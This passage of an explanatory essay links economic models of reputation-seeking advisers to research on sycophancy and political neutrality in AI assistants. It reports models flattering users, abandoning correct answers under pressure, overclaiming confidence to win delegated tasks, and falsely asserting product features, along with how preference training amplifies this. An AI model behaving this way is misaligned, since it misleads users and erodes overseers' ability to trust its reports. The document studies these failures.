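The more tolerant members changed significantly more when change is measured in odds, as in the theory, whether they were grouped by all their votes or only by later ones. When change is measured in probabilities, they changed slightly less under the grouping by later votes. That grouping is also questionable, because anyone who happened to vote for low rates late in her term would count as tolerant and would also show a large change. Grouping by all votes largely avoids this problem and supports the prediction on either scale.

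Hansen and McMahon reject several other explanations. Members' standards moved apart, whereas they should have converged if members were learning how the economy works. Deference by newcomers doesn't explain the change either. Experienced members did dissent 16 percentage points more often, but the less tolerant group grew softer over time, whereas a tough newcomer who deferred to softer colleagues should have grown tougher as she gained confidence. The change appeared regardless of what members did before joining or after leaving. In the working-paper version, *First impressions matter* (2011), Hansen and McMahon also found no evidence that industry had captured members.

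As in Morris's model, committee members protect their reputations for the sake of later policy, and move away from the bias that the public suspects. But a vote helps set the interest rate, so it isn't cheap talk. Much of the effect also corresponds to what Morris calls discipline, in which biased advisers restrain themselves. Hansen and McMahon simulated five years of decisions and found that a committee whose newcomers acted tough would choose the wrong rate 4.0 times on average, compared with 6.3 times if they didn't. The gain came mainly from members appointed from outside the Bank, who were more tolerant of inflation and voted more neutrally as newcomers.

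The Bank's own executives behaved more like Morris's honest adviser. As newcomers they voted for the higher rate when inflationary conditions were about 15% likely, but once experienced they did so only at about 44%, which is nearly neutral. If their later votes reveal their true preferences, as the model assumes, they began by voting for higher rates than they thought right to avoid seeming soft on inflation.

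### What would show an honest expert avoiding a suspected bias

A test for this kind of pandering would need a record of what each expert privately thought, which neither the climate articles nor the committee's votes provide. It would also need cases where the suspected bias changes, as it sometimes does when someone new is appointed. In 2011 the journalist Stephanie Flanders predicted that Mario Draghi would be especially tough on inflation at the European Central Bank, to rebut stereotypes about Italians. But with only one appointment, we can't tell whether he acted out of concern for his reputation or out of conviction.

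In an experiment, researchers could recruit labour economists who had advised both trade unions and employers, and ask them in confidence how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate. Each economist would then give a signed answer to an audience whose estimate the researchers had already measured. A short biography would mention either the union work or the employer work, chosen at random, and the economist would know which.

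| What the economist wants | Public answer if the biography mentions unions | Public answer if it mentions employers |
|---|---|---|
| To look unbiased | More job losses than in private | Fewer job losses than in private |
| To follow a norm of balance | Closer to the middle | Closer to the middle |
| To look competent | Closer to the audience's estimate | Closer to the audience's estimate |

The economists' answers should depend on the biography only if they wanted to look unbiased. If they cared about their reputation only because they wanted this audience to listen to them later, their answers should also stop depending on the biography when they knew they would never advise this audience again.

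## Tests of AI assistants: agreement with users and the appearance of neutrality

The experiment with the economists would be hard to arrange, but researchers can run something like it on an AI assistant as often as they like. They ask the same question many times and change only what they tell the assistant about the user. Most of these experiments measure sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Others test whether the public sees an assistant as politically neutral. These are different properties, because an assistant that agreed with every Democrat and every Republican would favour neither party even though its answers depended on who was asking.

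### How a sycophancy test works

The simplest test compares an assistant's answers to the same question with and without the user's opinion. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) built several versions in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. In one, the user suggests a wrong answer along with the question. In another, the user asks "Are you sure?" after the assistant has replied. In a third, the assistant comments on an argument, a poem or a mathematical solution that the user claims to like, dislike or have written.

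Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran these tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and used another model to judge the results. In 95% of comparisons, excluding ties, the assistant commented more positively on a piece of work when the user claimed to really like it than when the user made no such remark. When the user claimed to really dislike the work, the assistant's comments were more positive in 2% of comparisons.

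The model also gave way in arguments. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, and the model ended with the right one 60% of the time. An instruction to put accuracy first raised this to 82%, and one to put agreement first lowered it to 9%. On exam questions where the user expressed no view, accuracy stayed between 53% and 54% whatever the instruction. The instructions therefore changed how the model responded to disagreement but had little effect on its ability to answer correctly when the user expressed no view.

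An assistant can be right to change its answer because a user disagrees. Suppose it gives one of two answers a probability of 80%, and a user who is right 60% of the time prefers the other. By Bayes' rule, the assistant should lower that probability to 73% and keep its answer. If it had started at 55%, it should drop to 45% and switch to the user's answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that Atwell and colleagues measured models against this standard and found that the models move further toward users' beliefs than they should.

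A test of agreement with users can also work without a correct answer. Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum, each written once from each person's side. In 25% of the conflicts, the model told both people that they were not in the wrong.

### What raters reward

Preference training could teach a model to behave this way if raters prefer answers that agree with the user. Sharma and colleagues looked for such a preference in comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They described each pair of answers by 23 features and estimated how well each feature predicted the raters' choices. They found that agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors, but that training on these choices would also reward truthfulness.

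Since the user is often right, a preference for agreement is harmful only in some cases. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, tried to separate those cases from the harmless ones. They took comparisons from three datasets and had a Google model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. In a check on 299 answers, the model matched the majority of human judges 92% of the time.

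| Dataset | Who chose between answers | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When one answer was more agreeable than the other, raters chose it about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Much of this preference does no harm. On valid factual claims, the more agreeable answer won by 14 or 15 percentage points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and by 4 in Community Alignment. On moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, it won by 23 points in Chatbot Arena and 3 in HH-RLHF, but lost by 2 in Community Alignment. One possible reason for the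 difference is that Chatbot Arena's voters ask their own questions, while Community Alignment's annotators are taking part in a study of people's values.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters' general preference for agreement is too weak to support the usual explanation that models flatter users simply because human feedback trains them to. However, they didn't train a model on these datasets, and training could amplify a weak preference.

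The researchers did observe a small effect of this kind when a model replaced human raters. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed most likely to make an automated judge favour sycophantic answers, and had Claude Opus write scoring instructions for each. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong. The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on each set of instructions and on an opposite set. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to promote the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The gap had been only 0.3 points after ten steps. When the researchers chose 20 values at random instead, they found gaps in both directions.

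### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

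OpenAI gave a longer account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the assistant's memory of past conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so generally.

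Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users liked it, and later said this was the wrong decision.

The episode is unusually direct evidence that rewarding an assistant for users' approval can make it more sycophantic, since the company that set the rewards says so. But the company reports no comparison in which only the thumbs-up signal was removed, so its account doesn't establish how much that signal contributed.

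### When the assistant knows who is asking

An assistant with a profile of the user can guess opinions the user hasn't expressed. Thaler's senders made a similar guess when they learned a receiver's party, and they sent more false messages as a result.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each designed to draw unwarranted agreement from an assistant talking to a particular fictional user. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message. The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

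The choice of model mattered more than the profile. Without any profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48% across models. The newest models in the test came out in early 2026, and their successors may behave differently. Because the users were invented and the messages were deliberately difficult, these rates don't measure how often assistants agree inappropriately in ordinary use. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used real people's conversations and also found that past conversations and memory profiles often made models more agreeable.

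The evidence is more divided on questions with known answers. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five models with three memory systems on a benchmark in which a simulated user reveals a misconception during a conversation. The models gave more wrong answers that matched the user's beliefs when they used a memory system than when they had the plain chat history. Much of the increase arose when the system extracted notes from the conversation, perhaps because a note can keep the user's belief and omit the assistant's correction.

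*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), by contrast, found that personal information about the user did not make eight of nine models significantly more likely to agree with the user's mistakes on a set of exam questions. On a second set, one model agreed with wrong beliefs 57% of the time with the information and 67.8% without it. Users' mistaken opinions did make models less accurate on questions with known answers, and personalization made answers to open-ended questions more emotionally validating. These findings are compatible with the earlier result if a stored misconception leads to errors but ordinary personal details mostly affect the tone.

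Most tests involving politics measure the stance of an answer instead of its accuracy. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 13 models to comment on short news items about 450 policy questions. Some prompts described the user's political group, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives", some gave an opinion, and some did both. A panel of three models then scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). Some of the 13 models changed their stance more in response to the group, and others more in response to the opinion. Giving both usually changed a model's stance by less than the sum of their separate effects.

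Models may not shift equally for both parties. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a 2026 study in which Törnberg and Schimmel assigned political identities to users at random. Models became less liberal with conservative users and accommodated conservatives more than liberals, possibly because a model that starts left of centre has further to move to meet a conservative. Users can also reveal their politics without meaning to, for example by asking about the "death tax" rather than the "estate tax". *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tests whether a model's answers shift in response to contested terms like these, loaded premises or descriptions of the user.

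An assistant could change its stance without getting any facts wrong, for example by dwelling on the costs to business when talking to someone who cares about them. *PersistBench* (2026) uses a stricter definition that would exclude many such cases, because it requires a stored belief or political stance to inappropriately influence an answer that should be neutral and factual. One could test for this by asking about crime rates among immigrants in Texas, as Thaler did, and changing only the party in the user's stored profile.

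### Whether agreement looks unbiased

Users tend to trust an assistant more when it agrees with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They then ran three experiments in which 2,405 participants either imagined being in a personal conflict or discussed a real one of their own. Some received replies that took their side, and others were told they were in the wrong. The first group became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise, but they trusted the adviser more and were more willing to use it again.

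The differences in trust were modest. In an earlier preprint of the same title, which covers two of the experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants trusted the agreeing assistant 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Participants called the two assistants "objective" and "free from bias" about equally often. Believing that an adviser is objective also seems to make its agreement more persuasive. In the experiment that measured this, agreement did more to convince participants that they were right when they thought the adviser was more objective.

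*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 participants discussed four political topics, including gun control, with chatbots. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, the researchers instructed one chatbot to validate participants' beliefs and another to challenge them, and gave a third no instructions. Participants saw the validating chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased, although both had been instructed to take a side regardless of the evidence.

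These participants resemble the viewers of the Beirut coverage, who thought the broadcaster was hostile to their own side. As with the death penalty studies, distrust of an unwelcome view doesn't prove motivated reasoning. But the result suggests that an assistant can look unbiased to a user by taking that user's side, just as a newspaper can look unbiased to a conservative who suspects it of liberal bias by taking the conservative side.

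These experiments probably exaggerate the advantage of agreeing. In Cheng and colleagues' live conversations, the disagreeing assistant was told to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, whereas an honest adviser would sometimes have taken the user's side.

In a fairer comparison, Naveed and Fain tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to judge claims on their merits and remain respectful, told two to be agreeable to different degrees, and gave the fourth, the ordinary version, no special instructions. Each of 200 participants discussed three proposals with one version: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. On a five-point scale, participants' trust in the merits-first version averaged 3.73, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary version. The merits-first version also scored lowest for respect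 and satisfaction. The two agreeable versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary version on any of these measures, perhaps because the ordinary version already agreed with users so much.

The merits-first version was the most accurate when Naveed and Fain tested it under pressure, but participants had little chance to discover this, because nobody can look up the answer to whether a four-day week should be standard. They may also have objected more to its manner than to its disagreement. The instructions changed both, so the experiment doesn't show which one made participants trust it less.

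People can recognise sycophancy when a questionnaire draws attention to it. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots on uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. The chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic scored 2.3 standard deviations above the others, a very large difference.

Users seem much less likely to notice sycophancy while working. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had novices solve problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. When an interviewer asked whether they had noticed any differences, the vast majority couldn't tell the chatbots' styles apart. The chatbots in the two studies may have differed in how blatantly they flattered users, but someone trying to fix a technical problem also has little reason to think about flattery. An assistant's agreement can make it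 look less trustworthy only if the user considers that it might be flattering her, as a manager does when she suspects her staff of being yes-men.

### Whether the public sees a political slant

A company also has to consider how its assistant looks to people who disagree with one another. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected answers to 30 political questions from 24 models made by eight companies. They showed pairs of these answers to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 judgements. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans both thought nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Both groups rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's models the most slanted. The Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Hall works, adds that people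 saw a left-wing slant in nearly all the models on 18 of the 30 questions.

Democrats agreed with Republicans that the models leaned left, which suggests that both groups recognised something common to the answers. If people had only been seeing hostility to their own side, Democrats should have thought the models leaned right. But a perceived slant doesn't show that a model departed from its evidence. The researchers chose questions that depend mostly on values, and they don't think participants were mistaking facts for bias.

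They also tried to remedy this with a short instruction asking the models to be neutral. The instruction made the answers look less slanted, especially to Republicans, who then became modestly more interested in using the models. It worked partly by making the answers more ambivalent, which may be appropriate for a question about values but could mislead people about one that the evidence has settled, as balanced reporting on climate change did.

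AI companies now also have a reason to appear neutral to the federal government. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, that told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall objected that the effort to make AI "free from ideological bias" still lacked an explanation of how to define or measure such bias. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance on how agencies should write the truthfulness and neutrality requirements into their contracts. The order doesn't apply directly to the assistants that companies offer to the public.

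### How developers score neutrality

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative in wording. OpenAI's own GPT-5 thinking model grades the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1, looking for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint, beyond disagreeing about facts
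- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the assistant's own
- covering one side more fully when there are several legitimate views
- refusing to discuss a political question without good reason

OpenAI's earlier models had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models were nearly neutral on neutral or slightly slanted questions. Emotionally charged questions produced more bias, and liberal ones had a stronger effect than conservative ones.

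OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show signs of political bias. Most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of requests from opposite political perspectives, such as one to argue for a Democratic healthcare policy and one for a Republican policy. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks whether the model answers both in the same depth and with equally strong evidence. It separately records whether answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refuses. Anthropic ran 1,350 pairs on six models.

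| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Below 31% | Not stated |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Below 31% | Not stated |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic ran the comparison and also made two of the models and the grader. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the answers, its ratings for even-handedness matched Claude's 92% of the time, so the scores don't seem to depend much on Claude's judgement. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their companies' standing instructions, but GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic says that such instructions can noticeably affect even-handedness.

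Anthropic also trains its models to look neutral. It rewards answers that fit a list of character traits, one of which is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". The New York Times had a similar aim when it told journalists not to wear campaign buttons. Other traits concern substance, such as presenting objective data. Anthropic also says Claude should be factually accurate on every topic and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus.

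### Whether a balanced but false answer would pass

Neither company's political test gives a score for accuracy. Suppose several users ask whether human activity contributes to global warming, some convinced that it does and others that it doesn't. The table shows how three possible assistants would probably do. The entries follow from the published scoring rules and are not test results.

| What the assistant tells users | Does the answer change with the user's opinion? | Anthropic's even-handedness score | OpenAI's bias score |
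|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever each user already believes | Yes | High, if it helps both sides equally | Poor, because it amplifies users' views |
| Scientists are evenly divided | No | High | Good, unless the grader objects to the false claim |
| Humans contribute | No | Possibly lower, because one side gets weaker evidence | Good, if the grader treats the question as settled |

The assistant that says scientists are divided would do well on both political tests and pass any sycophancy test that only checks whether its answer changes with the user's opinion. The assistant that flatters everyone could do well on Anthropic's main measure, though it would rarely acknowledge opposing views. The accurate assistant could lose marks for even-handedness if someone asked it for research showing that warming is natural and it found little to offer.

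OpenAI's rules partly protect an assistant that answers accurately, because they allow disagreement about facts and require balanced coverage only where there are several legitimate views. But GPT-5 determines which views are legitimate, and if it misclassifies a settled question as open, it will penalise the accurate answer as one-sided.

Questions with known answers would expose false balance. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built should also detect false balance when the false claim comes from the user, because it first checks whether the claim is valid and then marks down an answer that fails to challenge a claim that needs correction.

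## What the models predict for AI assistants trained on users' trust

Preference training resembles the economists' problem of advice closely enough to compare the two part by part.

| In the models | In preference training |
|---|---|
| The adviser | The language model |
| The audience | A rater who compares answers, or a reward model fitted to raters' choices |
| The adviser's signal | Whatever the model has learned or looked up about the question |
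| Concern for reputation | The score |
| Concern for the decision | None, unless the score depends on what happens to the user |
| Later verification | Usually none before the rating |

A rated answer usually earns the same score whether the user's decision turns out well or badly, and this makes a large difference. In the worked case of Morris's model, the honest adviser loses something when the policy maker chooses badly, so she tells the truth until the later decision matters about 34 times as much as the present one. If raters judged only whether an assistant seemed unbiased, its score would give it no reason to tell the truth, and by Morris's argument it would only babble, meaning its answers would carry no information. Assistants don't babble, partly because raters also judge accuracy and developers reward some answers that a program can check, and partly because training starts from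 a model that already gives informative answers and changes it by a limited amount.

### Selection without a motive

The main difference between a trained assistant and the advisers in the economic models is that the assistant can learn to pander without foreseeing how it will be judged. Morris's social scientist slants her advice because she foresees what the policy maker will think of her. Training a language model makes high-scoring answers more common, so if raters prefer agreeable answers, the assistant comes to agree more often, whether or not it seeks a reputation.

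The computer scientists Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how strong the effect is. In the standard form of RLHF, developers maximise the reward while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. In the ideal case, the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(β × reward)

where β measures how hard the developers optimise.

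Suppose a model endorses a user's false claim in 30% of its answers before training, and raters choose an endorsing answer over a correcting one 59% of the time. In the usual reward model, the difference in reward between two answers is the log odds that raters choose one over the other, here log(0.59/0.41). If all endorsing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers earn another, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by (0.59/0.41)^β. The model then endorses the claim 38% of the time when β is 1 and 73% when β is 5. If it had started at 2%, it would reach only 11% even when β is 5. A weak preference among raters can therefore have a large effect, mainly on questions where the model's answers varied before training.

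The 59% comes from preference data analysed by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, which cover both true and false claims. Shapira and colleagues measured the reward for false claims directly. For each of many questions, they generated 64 answers that endorsed a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As the researchers generated more answers and kept only the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Optimising against the same reward model can therefore make an assistant more or less honest, depending on the question.

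Readers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model know how much outlets slant and discount confirming reports accordingly, so in the worked case a normal outlet misreports no more than 21% of its contrary signals. Selection in training lacks this limit when raters don't notice the slant, because they won't discount it. Thaler's receivers, for example, failed to allow for the effect of paying senders to seem truthful. Training could therefore make an assistant slant more than a newspaper would.

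### Language models that know what they stand to gain

Researchers can also apply the theory without training a model, by giving a language model the adviser's role and telling it what it stands to gain. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in a two-period version of their game, where an AI agent earns a fee for each task the user hands over. If the user expected honesty, she would take a claim of high confidence to mean that the task suited the agent, and would blame any failure on bad luck. The agent could then overclaim, and failing would not damage its reputation.

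The researchers gave a language model this role and told it its true chance of success on each task, so ignorance couldn't explain a false claim. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. The researchers calculate that this way of reporting eliminates 68% of the gains from delegation. About 71% of that loss comes from information missing from the reports, which the user couldn't recover however well she understood the agent.

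*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) describes a different pattern in a game where the adviser knows a number and wants the listener to act as if it were higher by a fixed amount. In equilibrium, the adviser gives only vague reports, which become vaguer as her bias grows. The language models instead reported almost exactly the number plus their bias, so a listener who knew the bias could subtract it. At the largest bias, their reports averaged 0.82 (excluding the Llama model) on a scale where 1 means the report reveals everything, compared with 0.18 in equilibrium.

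The two results are compatible if language models shift their reports in whichever direction their incentives favor. A listener can correct for a constant shift in a number, but if an agent can only report high or low confidence, the listener can't tell an inflated "high" from an honest one. Neither experiment trained a model on ratings, so both are weak evidence about what preference training does.

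### Raters' beliefs and suspicions

Raters usually score an answer before they know whether it is right. Gentzkow and Shapiro's model therefore predicts that answers will lean towards what raters already believe, especially on subjects where they seldom learn the truth.

The preference data fit this prediction loosely. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that on disputed moral and interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer won by 20 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, 15 in HH-RLHF and 3 in Community Alignment. On disputed factual claims, the margins were 8, 10 and 1. But the researchers measured agreement with the user, whose beliefs the rater may not share. Higher stakes also had no consistent effect. The overall margin rose from 8 points on low-stakes claims to 16 on high-stakes claims in Chatbot Arena, but fell from 12.5 to 3 in HH-RLHF.

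The harm to users depends on how much they allow for the assistant's slant. Suppose a user is 70% sure of a claim and thinks the assistant is right 80% of the time. If it agrees with her, she becomes 90% sure. If she knew it flattered her half the time and reported honestly the other half, its agreement would make her only 78% sure.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models this over a conversation. The user voices an opinion in each round, and with some probability the chatbot replies with whatever report would most strengthen it. One kind of user assumes the chatbot is impartial, while another considers that it may be flattering her and tries to estimate how often. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* studies a similar exchange with users who take the replies at face value. Each user becomes more certain of the hypothesis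 she started with, but as a group they come no closer to the truth.

Morris's model also predicts that an assistant suspected of leaning left will look more biased when it reports evidence favourable to the left, even when it is correct. Americans of both parties think that most assistants lean left. If raters do too, training an assistant to seem neutral should push its answers further right than the evidence supports, including on questions where raters have no opinion. If raters instead suspected flattery, they would reward disagreement, and training could produce an assistant that contradicts people for the sake of it. This seems less likely, because users rarely notice flattery while they are working.

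When similar numbers of raters suspect an assistant of opposite biases, Morris's reasoning implies that training would favour answers in the middle. This is harmless if the truth is also in the middle, but if the evidence has settled the question for one side, the assistant would repeat the mistake of reporters who gave climate sceptics equal space.

### Mixed raters and personal profiles

A newspaper whose readers are evenly divided gains nothing by slanting its coverage, because a slant that pleases one half disappoints the other. The same should hold for an assistant if its raters are evenly divided and its input doesn't indicate which of them will judge an answer.

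This second condition often fails, because users reveal their opinions in how they phrase their questions. If raters score answers to their own questions, a pool with equal numbers on each side can teach the model to agree with both. Shapira and colleagues similarly argue that the reward can favour agreement with users on opposite sides of the same issue, so balancing the sides in the data doesn't remove the problem. A mixed pool would work better if its members all judged the same answer to a neutrally worded question.

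Raters' preference for agreement was weakest in Community Alignment, the dataset with annotators from five countries. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that more representative pools of annotators may better capture people's dislike of unwarranted agreement. But the three datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, so the mix of annotators may not be the cause. A mixed pool also doesn't protect against a misconception that nearly everyone shares.

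Personalization divides the audience again. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, a divided market can support two newspapers that each slant towards their own readers. An assistant with a stored profile can slant towards a single user, and profiles increased inappropriate agreement in tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. Critics can also see a newspaper's slant, but the user may be the only person who sees a personalized answer.

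### When the assistant knows more than its raters

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, slant disappears as the outlet's evidence approaches perfect accuracy. This result depends on readers knowing how accurate the outlet is. Readers who know this expect the outlet to contradict them only when they are wrong, so a contrary report hardly lowers their trust in it. By the same reasoning, more capable assistants might be more honest if users know how accurate they are.

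Suppose an assistant knows the answer to a question, and a rater is 70% sure of the wrong one and can't check. He thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant never errs, and otherwise expects it to be right 80% of the time. If he expects honest answers, contradicting him lowers his 20% estimate to 16.5% and agreeing with him raises it to 22%, as for the newspaper in the worked case. The assistant's actual accuracy doesn't affect these figures. If he expected an assistant that sometimes errs to be right 99% of the time, contradicting him would lower his estimate only to 19.8%.

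The same amount of slant does more harm when the source is better informed. In the worked case, the newspaper lost only 2.1 percentage points of accuracy by misreporting 21% of its contrary signals, because some of those signals were wrong anyway. An assistant that always knew the answer would lose 6.3 points by misreporting the same share, because every answer it suppressed would have been true.

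These figures assume that the rater's confidence is justified on average. Suppose instead that he is 70% sure of his answer to each of ten unrelated questions but wrong on seven. An assistant that answered all ten correctly would contradict him seven times, while he expects an honest but ordinary source to do so about four times. By Bayes' rule, he should lower his estimate of the chance that the assistant never errs from 20% to about 6%.

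So the reassuring result doesn't hold when raters can't verify answers and don't expect the assistant to be right. A good record on questions where users can see how the answer turned out, such as whether a program runs, could raise their expectations. But someone who trusts an assistant to write code may still doubt what it tells him about immigration, particularly if he suspects its motives.

Hörner and Onuchic are more optimistic about ratings that compare two answers. In their model, one system has access to the correct answer, a number between −1 and 1, and the other guesses. The rater has her own rough estimate and can rule out answers too far from it. If she can rule out only one answer, she chooses the other, but if both are plausible, she can't tell which system has access to the correct answer.

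If she then tossed a coin, the guessing system would do best with an answer near the middle of the range, because she is less likely to rule it out. If she instead favours the more extreme answer by the right amount, answers near the middle bring no advantage and the informed system does best by telling the truth. When her estimate can be wrong by up to 0.5, she chooses the informed system 79% of the time. Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other arrangement, including a longer debate between the systems, would improve on this.

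In this model, the rater's estimate is never wrong enough to rule out the truth, but a rater with a firm misconception could rule out the correct answer and choose the guess. The preference data also contain little evidence that raters favour the less expected of two plausible answers. Even in the model, the guessing system can return to safe answers if the rater initially thinks it is more likely than its rival to be the informed one, as she might with a familiar brand.

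### Whether users reward more agreement

The analogy with pandering advisers holds only if agreement earns trust, and *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) gives the best reason to doubt that it does. The study's 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. They first said which way they were leaning, then either discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot, discussed it with one told to be more sycophantic, or decided without a chatbot.

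Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic too, giving 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Yet talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and made answers more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time.

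The models don't predict unlimited pandering. Gentzkow and Shapiro's outlet stops adding slant when agreeing with readers and contradicting them earn it the same reputation, and its readers are still better informed than if they had read nothing. Assistants may already be at a similar point. Conlon and Schwardmann themselves suggest that existing AI models may offer about as much validation as users want. If users don't reward extra flattery, it is hard to see why ratings or competition would keep producing more of it.

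The evidence against the analogy would be stronger if users preferred a chatbot less sycophantic than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann didn't test such a chatbot. In Naveed and Fain's study, participants trusted one less than the ordinary version, though perhaps because of its manner. Conlon and Schwardmann's results do count against the fear that ordinary sycophancy makes most decisions worse.

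### Rating answers after the outcome

The remedy that follows most directly from Gentzkow and Shapiro's model is to let raters learn the truth. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* on chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot knows the features of three products, and the customer has to ask about them. In ordinary preference training, the customer rates the conversation as soon as it ends, but in RLHS the customer first learns whether the purchase met their needs. A larger language model played the customers during training and simulated the outcomes.

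When customers rated the conversation immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to them fell. In one example, the chatbot falsely claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. The researchers then tested the trained models on 200 people.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
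| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the user (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

Before learning the outcome, people gave the two models nearly the same satisfaction ratings, although one was much more useful. The effect on sycophancy outside shopping was small. On a separate test where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the one trained with hindsight 0.667.

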